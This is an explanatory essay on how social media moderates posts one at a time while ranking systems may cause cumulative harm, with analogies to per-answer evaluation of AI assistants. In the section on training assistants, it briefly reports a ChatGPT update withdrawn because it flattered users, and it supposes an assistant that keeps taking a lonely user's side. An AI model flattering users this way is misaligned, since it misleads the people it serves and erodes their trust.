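# Item-level content moderation and system-level ranking harms: what social media teaches about evaluating AI assistants

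## Moderating posts, ranking feeds and scoring AI answers

Social media platforms control what users see through item-level moderation and ranking. Item-level moderation means judging each post on its own against the platform's rules. A ranking system is the software that chooses which posts a user sees and in what order. Suppose a woman posts that she skipped lunch all week to fit into a wedding dress. A reviewer compares the post with the platform's rule against promoting eating disorders, finds neither instructions nor encouragement, and rightly leaves it up. Now suppose a fifteen-year-old lingers on that post, and over the next week her feed shows her a hundred similar posts from a hundred accounts, all within the rules. A reviewer who checked them one by one would leave them all up without assessing her cumulative exposure, meaning everything she has seen over time taken as a whole.

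Researchers, courts and regulators have spent much of the past decade on situations like hers. Whether ranking causes the harm is still disputed. Some evidence suggests it does, but some large experiments found little effect. AI assistants (general-purpose chatbots built on language models, such as ChatGPT) raise a similar question, because their developers mostly test them one answer at a time.

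### How platforms moderate posts

Moderation starts from written rules. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, calls its rules the Community Standards. The company also restricts content that breaks a local law but not those rules, including over 27 million items in the second half of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

The oldest way to enforce such rules online is notice-and-takedown. Somebody notifies the host about a particular item, and the host examines it and removes it if the complaint holds. United States copyright law has worked this way since 1998. Since 2000, European law has shielded hosts from liability for unlawful material so long as they remove it promptly once they know of it. A notice may come from an ordinary user, a government or, in the European Union, a "trusted flagger", an organisation officially recognised for its expertise in spotting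 illegal content. Meta publishes information on reports from all three.

People post hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter, too many for notices alone to cover. Platforms therefore run classifiers, programs trained on posts that people have labelled, to estimate how likely a new post is to break a given rule. Typically the platform removes a post automatically when the estimate is very high and sends doubtful cases to a human reviewer. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* includes a "proactive rate", the share of items acted on that the company found before anyone reported them. Bullying is harder to find this way because an insult between strangers and a joke between friends can use the same words. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Q3 2021* (2021), the company sometimes waits for a report from the person who may have been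 bullied.

People whose posts are removed can usually appeal, and Meta restores posts it finds it removed by mistake. A few disputed cases go on to the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that Meta set up. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts enforcement precision at around 91% on Facebook. If precision has its usual meaning, roughly nine in every hundred enforcement actions are wrong. The company has also reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in a quarter. The two figures are compatible because Meta takes no action against most posts.

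### Prevalence

A count of removed posts gives little idea of what users saw, since a post may reach anywhere from nobody to millions of people. Facebook (2019) gave this as its reason for counting views. Meta defines prevalence as the estimated number of views that showed rule-breaking content, divided by the estimated number of all content views. Staff sample views and label whether the post shown in each one breaks the rules. Sometimes two people label the same post, and a third settles any disagreement. The measure excludes private messages.

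If 20 views in a sample of 10,000 showed rule-breaking content, prevalence is 20 ÷ 10,000, or 0.20%. Meta reported a similar prevalence, 0.20% to 0.21%, for violent and graphic content on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. Two quarters earlier it was 0.15% to 0.16%, and Meta attributed the rise to real-world events.

Adding the girl's hundred posts to the sample lowers prevalence to 0.198%. All the posts are within the rules, so the number of violations stays at 20 while the sample grows to 10,100. A feed could fill up with such posts and the published figure would improve slightly.

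Meta says prevalence assumes that harm is proportional to views. Twenty views of violating content count the same whether they came from twenty people or one. Measured prevalence can also change when labelling changes. On Instagram, it rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% for adult nudity in late 2025, and Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and review workflows. Prevalence is a sensible way to estimate how much rule-breaking material got past enforcement, and it is better for this than a count of removals.

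### How a platform ranks a feed

Twitter, now called X, used to show people what the accounts they followed had posted or retweeted, newest first. In 2016 it introduced a ranked feed. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes the change in his 2023 essay *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The order of posts matters a great deal because people stop scrolling. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds.

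Most platforms use engagement-optimized ranking, which orders posts by the engagement they are predicted to produce. Engagement means measured user actions such as clicks, comments, reshares, time spent and return visits. Narayanan explains that a company may want users who are satisfied and still around in a year, but it cannot trace that outcome back to one decision about one post, whereas it can measure engagement with every post right away.

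The ranking system first gathers candidate posts. Facebook (2021) put the number at more than a thousand a day for an average user, and Meta says the system leaves out posts already flagged for breaking the rules. On X, under the code published in 2023, the pool was roughly 1,500 posts per request and included posts from accounts the user does not follow. A lightweight model cuts the pool down (to about 500 at Facebook), and heavier models then estimate the probability that the user will take each kind of action on each remaining post. Meta says it runs over 100 prediction models using thousands of signals, including how long a person looks at different kinds of post, so the girl who lingered on the wedding-dress post gave the system a signal without pressing anything.

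The system then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of the action)

Finally it sorts the posts by score. In *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?*, Facebook staff Lada, Wang and Yan (2021) describe a user called Juan, who is more likely to "like" a friend's running video but more likely to comment on an article about the Milky Way. They give no weights, so the table below uses three that X published in 2023, as reported by Li and Gao (2026) in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*. The probabilities are invented, and real systems add up many more actions.

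| Predicted action | Weight | Running video | Milky Way article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 4% |
| Repost | 1.0 | 3% | 1% |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.5% | 2% |
| Score | | 0.1975 | 0.3000 |

The article ranks first because one expected reply is worth 27 expected likes. In August 2026 X published new weights that cut the reply weight to 5.0. If the other two weights are unchanged, the video now scores 0.155 and the article 0.130, so the video ranks first even though Juan's tastes and the posts are the same.

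Li and Gao distinguish the formula's probabilities, which are forecasts, from its weights, which are the platform's judgment of what each reaction is worth. Facebook's engineers say they base their weights on surveys asking people which interactions they found meaningful, though the public learned the actual 2018 weights from leaked documents.

Adding the terms together also lets plenty of one reaction make up for the absence of another, so a post that nobody will answer can still rank high on likes and reposts. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 formula in a simulation calibrated on posts about the 2024 US election. Changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of posts linking to low-credibility sources, and sometimes increased it. Holding back posts with few predicted replies or quotes did reduce it. These results come from simulated users, and nobody outside X can run the same comparison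 on the real feed.

Outsiders cannot fully inspect the real system either. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced X's published code backwards from the finished timeline and found 13 points where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release. The parts that decide which posts X filters out and how it ranks the rest were among the hardest to inspect.

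Facebook's engineers say the main scoring pass scores each story independently, so up to that point ranking works item by item, as moderation does. Only the final pass considers the list as a whole. The rules that Facebook and Meta describe for this pass concern format and source. They prevent several videos, or several posts from one Page, from appearing in a row. Narayanan also mentions variety of topic, so practice may differ between platforms. Rules about format and source alone would allow a run of dieting posts if they came from different accounts and mixed photos with videos.

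### A/B tests and holdouts

Companies usually decide whether to keep a ranking change by running an A/B test. They randomly assign users to two groups, give only one the new version, and compare the groups' behavior, for example how many people open the app on a given day. Because assignment is random, analysts can attribute a clear difference between two large groups to the change.

A holdout is a group of users whom the company keeps on an older version, or without a feature, for a long time after everyone else has changed. Comparing the holdout with everyone else gives the combined effect of many launches, including effects that take months to appear. A longer test can also reverse the result of a short one. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year, as Narayanan recounts in his Knight First Amendment Institute essay.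 Facebook also had a holdout for ranking. *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists an internal survey of people in a "2018 Relevance Ranking Holdout". In another of the listed documents, a presentation from May 2018, an employee wrote that usage and engagement drop immediately wherever Facebook switches ranking off.

These experiments are the best evidence a platform has about its own feed, but they have two limits. They capture only the outcomes that somebody chose to measure, and app opens are easier to measure than sleep or self-esteem. Also, comparing the two groups is valid only if what happens to one does not affect the other, and Narayanan points out that collective harms break this condition. If a ranking change damaged an election, both groups would live with the same result, and the difference between them could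 be zero.

### How developers train and test an AI assistant

An AI assistant begins as a language model trained to predict text. To make it answer questions well, developers collect many judgments about individual answers. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes two or more answers to the same prompt and a person picks the best one. Some developers have another AI model choose instead, guided by written principles.

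From these choices they train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. In the standard version, developers fit the numbers so that the gap between two answers matches how often raters prefer one to the other:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance. The developers then adjust the assistant over many rounds to produce answers with higher rewards, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. The rater may see the earlier turns of a conversation, but each reward applies to a single answer.

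Many assistants also show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and developers can use those ratings in training. OpenAI did so for a 2025 ChatGPT update, which the company soon withdrew because it flattered users. A reward model trained on these ratings closely resembles Facebook's "like" prediction, because both predict how a user will react to one item. A reward model trained on scores from paid raters who follow written instructions resembles it less, since a developer can tell the raters to mark down a pleasing answer that is false.

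Raters are often asked to look for answers that are "helpful, honest and harmless", three criteria that researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude assistant, proposed in 2021. A helpful answer does what the user is trying to get done. An honest one is accurate and makes clear how certain it is. A harmless one doesn't abuse people or assist in something dangerous. The three can conflict, as when someone asks how many sleeping pills are fatal.

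Testing before release works in a similar way. Developers assemble a fixed set of prompts, collect the assistant's answers, have people or another model grade each answer, and report the average. If graders reject 10 answers out of 2,000, the failure rate is 0.5%. This is per-response evaluation, and the fraction has the same shape as prevalence, with answers in place of views. In one respect it is weaker. Prevalence comes from a sample of what users really saw, while a test set contains what the developer thought to ask, and its mix of prompts need not match real use. (Some developers also grade samples of real conversations.)

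Suppose the user in a test prompt feels that his friends have let him down, and the assistant replies with sympathy and takes his side. This answer appears once in the test set, and a grader could reasonably pass it on all three counts, but a lonely user may receive some version of it every evening for a year.

### Dates, 2016 to 2026

- February 2016: Twitter introduces its ranked feed.
- January 2018: Facebook announces that its feed will favour "meaningful social interactions".
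- September 2018: United Nations investigators publish their full report on Myanmar, including Facebook's role there.
- January 2021: the Oversight Board publishes its first decisions on Meta's moderation.
- October 2021: Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, testifies before the US Congress.
- September 2022: a London coroner finds that online content contributed to the death of Molly Russell, aged 14.
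- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- August 2023: risk-assessment duties under the EU's Digital Services Act begin to bind the first very large platforms.
- April 2025: OpenAI withdraws a ChatGPT update that made the assistant flatter its users.
- August 2026: X publishes new ranking weights, with less weight on replies.

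## Theory: how acceptable items can add up to harm

Perfect item-level moderation would bring prevalence to zero. It would also make every feed harmless if a feed's harm were the sum of separate harms from each post, each large enough for a rule to catch. Four mechanisms break this condition. Harm may depend on how much a person sees (dose), who sees it (selection), how exposure changes what people later choose and write (feedback), or whether many people receive the same small push (correlation). These mechanisms can operate together, but each requires different evidence.

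### Dose

Suppose a user sees 300 posts a day. At first 6% of them, or 18 a day, are sad but permitted, such as posts about breakups, bereavements and feeling worthless. Some weeks later the share is 40%, or 120 a day. None of the posts break a rule, so the prevalence of violations is zero at both times.

Whether the second feed is worse depends on D(k), the harm from seeing k such posts in a day, which the example has to assume. If D grows in proportion to k, harm rises 6.7 times. If it grows with the square of k, harm rises 44 times. If harm begins only at 150 posts a day, neither feed causes any. Sad posts may also comfort some sad people.

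The shape of D also determines whether a platform could fix the problem post by post. In the proportional case, every sad post does the same small harm, which a yes-or-no rule treats as zero. The platform could instead give each post a small score and add up the scores for each user. In the squared case, the first post adds 1 unit of harm and the 120th adds 239. The harm of a post depends on how many came before it, so no score based on the post alone can be right. Order may matter too, and a count doesn't capture it, since 120 sad posts scattered through the day give the same count as the same posts in one run after midnight.

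### Selection

A hundred people who each see 18 sad posts a day see 1,800 between them. If fifteen of them see 120 each and the other eighty-five see none, the total is still 1,800. Now suppose each sad post does one unit of harm to those fifteen people and none to anybody else. Spread evenly, the posts do 270 units of harm a day (15 × 18). Concentrated on the fifteen, they do 1,800. In general:

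average harm = average susceptibility × average exposure + covariance of susceptibility and exposure

where susceptibility is the harm one such post does to a given person. A platform that counted sad posts directly would still miss the change unless it looked at how they were distributed over users.

Ranking could produce this concentration without anyone intending it. Narayanan, in his Knight First Amendment Institute essay, writes that most recommendation systems estimate how similar users engaged with similar posts. They predict individuals poorly (on most platforms people engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts), but in his view they are good at finding the subset of people who are receptive to niche material. In his example, which is benign, TikTok can find videos about Princeton restaurants for a resident who likes food, even though the town is too small to support its own food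 account. The same matching would send sad posts to people who linger on them. This raises the covariance only if the people who linger are also the people the posts hurt, which is an empirical question.

### Feedback

Feedback between a user and the ranking system could produce the 40% feed in the dose example. Let s be today's share of sad posts. Suppose that a user who sees more of them lingers on more of them, and that the system responds by making tomorrow's share g × s. With g = 1.1, the share grows from 6% to 40% in twenty days, although the first day's change is only about two posts. With g below 1, the share shrinks. With g above 1, the growth eventually stops because the user gets bored or the platform mixes in other topics. Estimating g requires following the same people over time.

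Authors also respond to what ranking rewards. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them. Misleading or sexualized thumbnails became ubiquitous, and the company then switched to expected watch time. Narayanan cites research on American politicians who became less civil because uncivil posts drew more attention. He also notes that ranking can compound a small difference: if one of an author's two posts is 10% more engaging, it may end up with a hundred times the reach. An author who sees that has a strong reason to write more posts like the successful one, and can do so without breaking any rule.

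### Correlation

Suppose a million users each estimate what share of the national budget goes to foreign aid, and each is typically off by σ = 10 percentage points. If N people's errors have a correlation of ρ with one another, the variance of their average error is:

(σ² / N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0, the errors cancel, and the average is typically off by 0.01 points. With ρ = 0.01, it is typically off by 1 point, and adding another million users would barely reduce that error. The variance is about 10,000 times larger than with ρ = 0. These numbers are illustrative too.

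Each person's error can be split into a part everyone shares, with variance ρσ², and a private part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Such a small correlation matters because averaging the errors of a million people removes nearly all of the private part but none of the shared part. A feed that shows everyone the same slightly misleading story adds to the shared part, and so would an AI assistant that gave millions of people the same slightly slanted answer.

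The feed can make users' average estimate less accurate even as it makes each user better informed. Suppose it halves everyone's typical error to 5 points but leaves a correlation of 0.01 between their errors. Any test on individual users would find that the feed made them better informed. But their average is now typically off by half a point, fifty times more than when their errors were larger but independent. That might be a good trade for most purposes, but it is a bad one where the average itself decides something, as in a referendum.

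### A model of ranking and misinformation

In *Ranking for engagement* (*Journal of Public Economics*, 2026), Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio model a feedback loop in which nobody tries to mislead anyone. People want to know the true value, θ, of some quantity, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Each person starts with a private impression of it, and each news article reports an estimate. The impressions and estimates both follow a bell curve centered on θ, so most are roughly right, and errors on one side balance errors on the other.

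From a headline a person can tell only which side an article is on. Most people prefer to click on their own side, and everyone is more likely to click on articles near the top. After reading, a person may "highlight" the article, which covers liking and sharing, but only if it is close to her own view. Her chance of being someone who highlights at all rises with the distance of her view from the middle. In the simplest version of the formula the chance is:

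1 − e^(−z²/2)

where z is that distance in standard deviations. Somebody exactly in the middle never highlights anything. At one standard deviation the chance is 39%, and at two it is 86%.

The platform adds 1 to an article's popularity for a click and a further η for a highlight. It sorts the articles by popularity, shows the list to the next person, and repeats. Before ranking affects clicks, an article's expected popularity is roughly proportional to 1 + ημ, where μ is the expected number of highlights per click. In an invented example, μ is 0.02 for a moderate article and 0.10 for an extreme one. If highlights add nothing (η = 0), both articles score 1. If η = 100, the moderate article scores 3 and the extreme one 11. The extreme article moves up, gets more clicks because it is higher, and so reaches more of the people who will highlight it.

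In simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased the average distance between what people read and the truth from 2.4 to 3.6, even though the supply of articles did not change. The gap between what the two sides read grew from 1.8 to 2.8. Clicks and highlights also rose, so the platform has a reason to choose a high η. Readers drift away from accurate articles because those articles collect fewer highlights, an effect Germano and colleagues call "crowding out the truth." When they let the platform personalize the ranking for each side, engagement and polarization rose further, with little effect on misinformation.

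The result depends on people with extreme views being more likely to highlight articles. If everyone is equally likely to highlight, a higher η lowers both misinformation and polarization, because most people are near the truth and their highlights push accurate articles up. Which case applies seems to vary with the subject. Germano and colleagues cite a 2015 study of over 10 million American Facebook users in which shares of political news were concentrated at the two extremes, while shares of sport and entertainment were not. On this account, engagement-optimized ranking with the same weights could work well for restaurant reviews and badly for elections.

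The model also places the truth in the middle, so an article far from the centre is false. Germano and colleagues acknowledge that the results may change when the point dividing the two sides is far from the truth. The model leaves out friendships, fact-checkers and authors who adapt. People's views never change, so "misinformation" here means what people read, which may differ from what they believe. The mathematics relies on an approximate link between popularity and rank that Germano and colleagues checked only by simulation. In Li and Gao's simulation of X's formula, changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of low-credibility sources, which is a reason not to expect the effect of η to carry over directly to a real feed.

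Germano and colleagues also looked for the effect in surveys from before and after January 2018, when Facebook gave shares and reactions more weight. In Italy, the proportion of people placing themselves outside the moderate centre rose by 4.6 percentage points more among those who formed political opinions through the internet than among others, though the survey did not ask about Facebook. In the United States, where they could compare Facebook users with users of other platforms, the difference was about 7 points. They report that Italians' hostility toward opposing parties rose by 0.9 standard deviations, but their own table implies about 0.12. The people in these comparisons chose their own media, and randomized experiments on Facebook in 2020 found no significant change in political attitudes.

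### Why engagement can part from value

The platform in this model maximizes engagement, and accuracy suffers as a side effect. This is proxy failure, in which someone uses a measure to stand in for a goal, but past some point raising the measure stops serving the goal.

Let engagement be E = V + B, where V is what a post is worth to the reader and B is everything else that makes people react, such as a misleading thumbnail or a quarrel in the comments. Across all posts, E may track V fairly well. But a ranked feed shows only the few posts with the highest E out of a thousand or more, and a post can get there through a high V or a high B. If V and B are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, then on average half of a top post's lead over the average post comes from B. Readers still get better posts than they would at random, but the engagement figures overstate the gain by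 a factor of two. Readers end up worse off only under some further condition, such as B itself being harmful, or authors finding B easier to produce than V and moving their effort there, as happened with the thumbnails.

A better measure of V would help, but platforms have the most data on users' least deliberate behavior. Narayanan quotes YouTube researchers who in 2016 trained their system on what people watched rather than on thumbs-up clicks or surveys, because there was vastly more viewing data. He imagines a TikTok user who swipes past a doctor's reminder about flu shots because the doctor doesn't look like her idea of a doctor, then lingers on an angry video and later regrets it.

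A sceptic can reply that what people do is better evidence of what they want than what they tell a survey, and that whoever calls the angry video worthless is only imposing a taste. There is something to this. Germano and colleagues score outcomes for society as

ψ × engagement − (1 − ψ) × misinformation × polarization

and the best η is near zero when ψ is near 0 and as large as possible when ψ is near 1. The model cannot supply ψ, which is a judgment about how much people's enjoyment counts. The argument that survives the sceptic's reply is about other people: a user who shares an extreme article changes what strangers see, and her enjoyment does not compensate them. Germano and colleagues therefore suggest taxing the platform for each highlight, since a regulator can count likes and shares without deciding which articles are false.

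### Amplified relative to what?

Much of this reasoning compares a ranked feed with some other feed, and critics object that no neutral feed exists for comparison. Daphne Keller, a Stanford scholar and former associate general counsel at Google, develops this objection in *Amplification and Its Discontents* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2021). Almost any act that draws attention to something could count as amplifying it, even putting it online or placing it in the middle of the screen.

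Reverse-chronological order, the usual candidate for a neutral feed, has its own problems. An account that posts every few seconds can flood it. If fifty people you follow repost the same item, strict chronology shows it fifty times, and showing it only once is already a ranking decision. A strictly chronological feed also couldn't demote posts, so users would probably see more borderline content, which comes close to breaking a rule without breaking it. Ranking by users' votes is no more neutral, since organized groups can rig the votes. Narayanan writes in his Knight First Amendment Institute essay that reverse-chronological order is itself an algorithm and that it too favours accounts that already have a large audience. The institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* adds that ranking is only one of the things that determine reach, along with moderation, account recommendations, search and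 users' behavior, so even a measured difference may not be due to ranking.

Even if all of these objections hold, researchers can still measure amplification as long as they name the baseline. Tech Policy Press' *Making Amplification Measurable* lists a chronological feed, a random selection and an earlier version of the same system as reasonable baselines, none of them universally correct. Suppose the user who sees 120 sad posts a day would have seen 18 in a chronological feed, 6 in a random one and 100 under last month's ranking. The amplification of sad posts is then 6.7, 20 or 1.2. The first figure measures the effect of ranking given the accounts she follows, the second measures the combined effect of her choices and the platform's compared with chance, and the third measures the effect of the latest change. Someone deciding whether to reverse that change needs only the third.

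The dose argument also doesn't depend on there being a neutral feed. If 120 sad posts a day hurt a user and another feasible design would have hurt her less, the platform has a reason to prefer that design, regardless of which one people call natural. Similarly, doctors compare a new drug with a placebo or the existing treatment without first settling what an untreated life would be like.

The objection has more force in law, because a statute that made platforms liable for whatever they "amplify" would need a single definition that covers every case. Keller, who is largely sceptical of such laws, is writing about that problem, but she accepts that the word has a rough conventional meaning and uses it herself.

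Feedback also makes the effects of ranking harder to measure. When a researcher switches some users to a chronological feed, people who have spent years writing for a ranked feed keep writing the same way, so the chronological feed already contains part of the effect. A small difference between the two feeds could mean that ranking matters little, or that it has already changed what people post.

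## Single-case review: the Meta Oversight Board

The Oversight Board's rulings show in detail how item-level moderation handles difficult posts. In each one, the Board describes a post, applies Meta's rules to it and gives reasons, often explaining how Meta dealt with the post internally. Like a medical case report, a ruling can establish that something happens but not how often. The Board can take up only questions within its remit, so we can infer little about ranking from how few of its rulings address it.

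### What the Board can decide

Most cases begin with a user who disputes Meta's decision to remove her post or to leave up a post she reported. Under the Board's bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025), she must first exhaust Meta's own appeals, and then has fifteen days to take the case to the Board. Meta can also refer cases that it considers significant and difficult. A committee of Board members picks the cases, and a standard case goes to a panel of five, including at least one person from the region that the post mainly affects. The Board cannot review private messages, marketplace listings or anything on WhatsApp.

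The ruling on the post binds Meta, which must restore or remove the post within seven days unless doing so could break the law. Meta must also look for identical posts in a similar context and act on them if it judges that it has the capacity. The rest of the Board's output is advisory, and consists of recommendations attached to rulings and policy advisory opinions that Meta requests on general questions. Meta must respond publicly to this advice within sixty days but may reject it.

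Under its charter (2023), the Oversight Board can request information from Meta, interpret Meta's rules, order Meta to allow or remove a post, reverse a designation such as "graphic violence" that put a warning screen on the post, and publish its reasons. The charter rules out any other powers. Neither the charter nor the bylaws mention ranking or demotion (showing a post to fewer people without removing it). Meta may ask the Board how to treat a post beyond whether to keep it up, and may make further remedies available to the Board, but the Board cannot order Meta to change a ranking weight.

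The Board's remit has also grown recently. Until 2026 users could appeal only decisions about specific posts, and the Board planned a pilot on penalties against whole accounts, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026* (2025). *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), a December announcement from the Oversight Board, describes one such case. Meta had permanently disabled an Instagram account with Romanian fascist leaders in its profile picture and a racial slur in its name. According to Meta, the account had posted nothing else. Other account cases may involve years of posts, but they will still be about what a person published, so they will not cover users' cumulative exposure to content.

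The fifteen-year-old whose feed filled with dieting posts therefore has little to bring to the Board. If she reported all hundred posts and appealed each time Meta left one up, the Board would be right to uphold Meta every time. The ranking system showed her the hundredth post after the other ninety-nine, but she cannot appeal that, and Meta has no rule about it for a panel to interpret.

The Board's stated interests have shifted too. An earlier version of its *Strategic Priorities* named "Curation of Content" and called for more openness about how automated systems affect what users see. The current version covers automation, AI-generated content and the rights of young people, but it doesn't name feed ranking.

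### The Trump decision

During the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, Facebook (as Meta was then called) removed two posts by President Trump. The next day it suspended him indefinitely, and it later asked the Oversight Board to review the suspension. *Case decision 2021-001-FB-FBR* (2021) upheld the restriction but rejected the indefinite suspension as a penalty, because Facebook normally removed posts, suspended people for a fixed period or disabled accounts permanently. The Board gave Facebook six months to choose a penalty consistent with the rules for other users.

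The Board sent Facebook 46 questions. Facebook declined to answer seven and answered two only in part, according to Tech Policy Press' *Facebook Oversight Board Punts Ultimate Trump Decision Back to Facebook*. The unanswered questions included how News Feed and other features affected the visibility of Trump's posts, and whether Facebook had researched those design decisions in relation to January 6, or planned to. The Independent's *These are the questions Facebook refused to answer about Donald Trump's ban* reported that one of Facebook's reasons was that some of the information was "not reasonably required" for the decision.

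The Board could decide whether a post praised rioters from its words and circumstances, regardless of how many feeds carried it. But the Board was also judging the penalty, and for that it needed to know whether something milder would have worked. If ranking had supplied most of the views of Trump's posts, Facebook could have cut his reach sharply, months earlier, by demoting them. If ranking had added little, demotion would have achieved little and the case for suspending him was stronger. The Board wrote that Facebook's refusal to answer questions made it hard to judge whether "less severe measures, taken earlier, may have been sufficient" (quoted in DispatchLIVE, *Did Facebook's algorithms amplify Donald Trump's violent rhetoric*, 2021). Julie Owono, a member of the Board, said that the questions Facebook refused to answer were precisely about what happened before January 6 (WBOI, 2021).

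In February the Knight First Amendment Institute had urged the Board to delay its ruling until Facebook commissioned an independent study of its design decisions, according to the institute's *Knight Institute Responds to Oversight Board's Decision Upholding Suspension*. The Board ruled without that study, but recommended that Facebook publish a full report on how it might have contributed to the narrative of electoral fraud. The report was to include "an open reflection on Facebook's design and policy choices", according to the Board's press release.

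Facebook replied in June 2021 by setting the suspension at two years from January 7, and it restored the accounts in early 2023. It did not promise the report. Instead it pointed to its cooperation with official investigations and to research on the 2020 election that it had begun with outside academics. That research produced valuable experiments on how ranking affects ordinary users, but they ended before January 6 and were not designed to measure how far News Feed had spread Trump's posts.

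The bylaws still allow such a refusal. Meta must give the Board the post, its location, some details about the people involved, the history of the case and the reasons for Meta's decision. Engagement and reach figures are on a separate list of things Meta "may" provide, and it can decline if it decides the Board doesn't reasonably need them.

### From a case to a system

The Board has learned more about Meta's systems when the company has asked for its advice. Under its cross-check program, Meta gives posts by politicians, celebrities, business partners and other selected users extra review before removing them. During the Trump case, Facebook told the Board that the program applied to a small number of decisions. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal*, using leaked documents, reported that it covered millions of users, and Facebook then requested an opinion. The Board delivered it in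 December 2022 with 32 proposals, according to the Oversight Board's *How we do our work*.

The Board found that when a first check judged that a listed user's post broke the rules, the post could stay up until the extra review ended, which took more than five days on average. This delay matters because posts get most of their views early. If a post's views halve each day, it gets 97% of its total views in the first five days, so removing it then prevents only 3%. The Board also found that Meta had not tracked whether cross-check made its decisions more accurate. A panel reviewing one celebrity's post might have noticed that the decision took a week, but it could not have worked out the average delay or learned that nobody was measuring accuracy. Meta agreed to most of the Board's proposals in full or in part.

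Cross-check came up again in October 2026, when Meta removed accounts of the "No Kings" movement while the movement was preparing nationwide protests. The Board said the accounts should have been in cross-check, which would probably have prevented the error (The National, *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*, 2026). Meta's spokesman blamed an automated system that had reacted to a spike in "reading" behavior. If he was right, reviewers could not have found the cause by examining the movement's posts.

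In March 2026 the Board gave another opinion at Meta's request, on expanding Community Notes, a program in which users write corrections to other people's posts. *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Meta confirmed to the Board that a note does not affect a post's distribution, so a corrected post can spread as widely as before. The Board warned that notes often appear late and that few reach users, and it proposed criteria for keeping the program out of some countries, such as those with repressive governments. It had little evidence on the program's results; Meta said it had only limited data from the American trial.

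Ordinary cases sometimes also show how the wider system works. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted an apparently AI-generated video in which a Scottish councillor seemed to welcome refugees "even if they rape our women". The councillor and another person reported the video, but Meta's systems did not prioritize it for human review. Both people appealed, and still no human reviewed it, according to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026). The other person then took the case to the Board, which ordered Meta to remove the video as hate speech. The case shows that a post can be reported twice and appealed twice without any human review, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

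The Board also made nine recommendations, including that Meta's algorithms reduce the distribution of content classified as high risk (PetaPixel, *Meta's Oversight Board Orders the Company to Remove Deepfake Videos From Facebook*, 2026). Meta had to remove the video, but the recommendation about ranking was not binding.

In two other rulings from 2026, the Board worried about too little distribution. Videos from India and Brazil showed sexual harassment on buses, with captions condemning it. Meta removed them, then restored them with warning screens and made them ineligible for recommendation. The Board objected that this could keep campaigners from reaching the public. NDTV Profit's *Fix 'Creepshot' Guidelines For Advocacy, Oversight Board Tells Meta* reports that the Board asked Meta to separate warning screens from limits on recommendation. Both videos were back online, so they already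 had what the Board's usual remedies would provide.

### Douek's objection

In *Content Moderation as Administration* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2022), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues against governing platforms mainly by correcting individual errors. In what she calls the standard picture of moderation, the platform's rules resemble laws, its moderators resemble judges, and a user who gets a bad decision deserves an appeal. Lawmakers who accept this picture try to make platforms accountable by guaranteeing each user a hearing.

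Douek thinks this picture misdescribes content moderation. Platforms make an enormous number of decisions, mostly with software, and some error is unavoidable. The important choices come earlier, when staff decide where to set a classifier's threshold, how many reviewers to hire for each language, or how to design the product. Suppose one threshold wrongly removes 900 posts a day and misses 5,000 that break the rules, while a higher one would wrongly remove 400 and miss 9,000. Successful appeals might restore all 900 posts without anyone asking which threshold is better. People whose posts were wrongly removed also have a strong reason to appeal, while people harmed by the missed posts may never know they could have reported them.

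She would borrow from administrative law, which governs how public agencies make decisions in bulk. A platform might have to separate the staff who enforce its rules from the staff who handle growth and lobbying, publish its moderation plans, and submit to audits. The European Union takes a similar approach by requiring very large platforms to assess systemic risk.

Sampling supports her on one point. Meta's precision figure implies that about 9% of its enforcement actions on Facebook are wrong. If the Board reviewed fifty randomly chosen actions a year, its estimate of that rate would typically fall between 1% and 17%. But the Board picks cases because they are difficult or important, so the share of rulings against Meta is almost useless for estimating the overall error rate. A chatbot developer who reads only the conversations that users complained about has the same problem.

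### What single cases add

The Board's defenders can reply that statistics depend on judgments that someone must make and explain. Prevalence counts views of rule-breaking posts, so someone must first decide which posts break the rules. In the Scottish case, a majority held that the video accused refugees as a group of serious crimes, while a minority thought it targeted the councillor's supposed opinions. All of the video's views or none of them would count toward the prevalence of hate speech, depending on who labelled it. Members also disagreed about whether it deserved a strong label, a mild one or removal as misinformation. A written ruling lets outsiders see these disagreements and argue with the result, and under the charter it is highly persuasive in later cases with similar facts.

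Reviewing a case can also restore a post that Meta wrongly removed, which matters more to the person who posted it than learning that the error rate fell from 9% to 8%. Some rulings lead to wider changes. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* reports that Meta has implemented 75% of its more than 300 recommendations, and credits them with changes to algorithms that better protect satire and awareness-raising posts. These are the Board's own claims, and the percentage counts a clearer notification to users the same as a review of News Feed.

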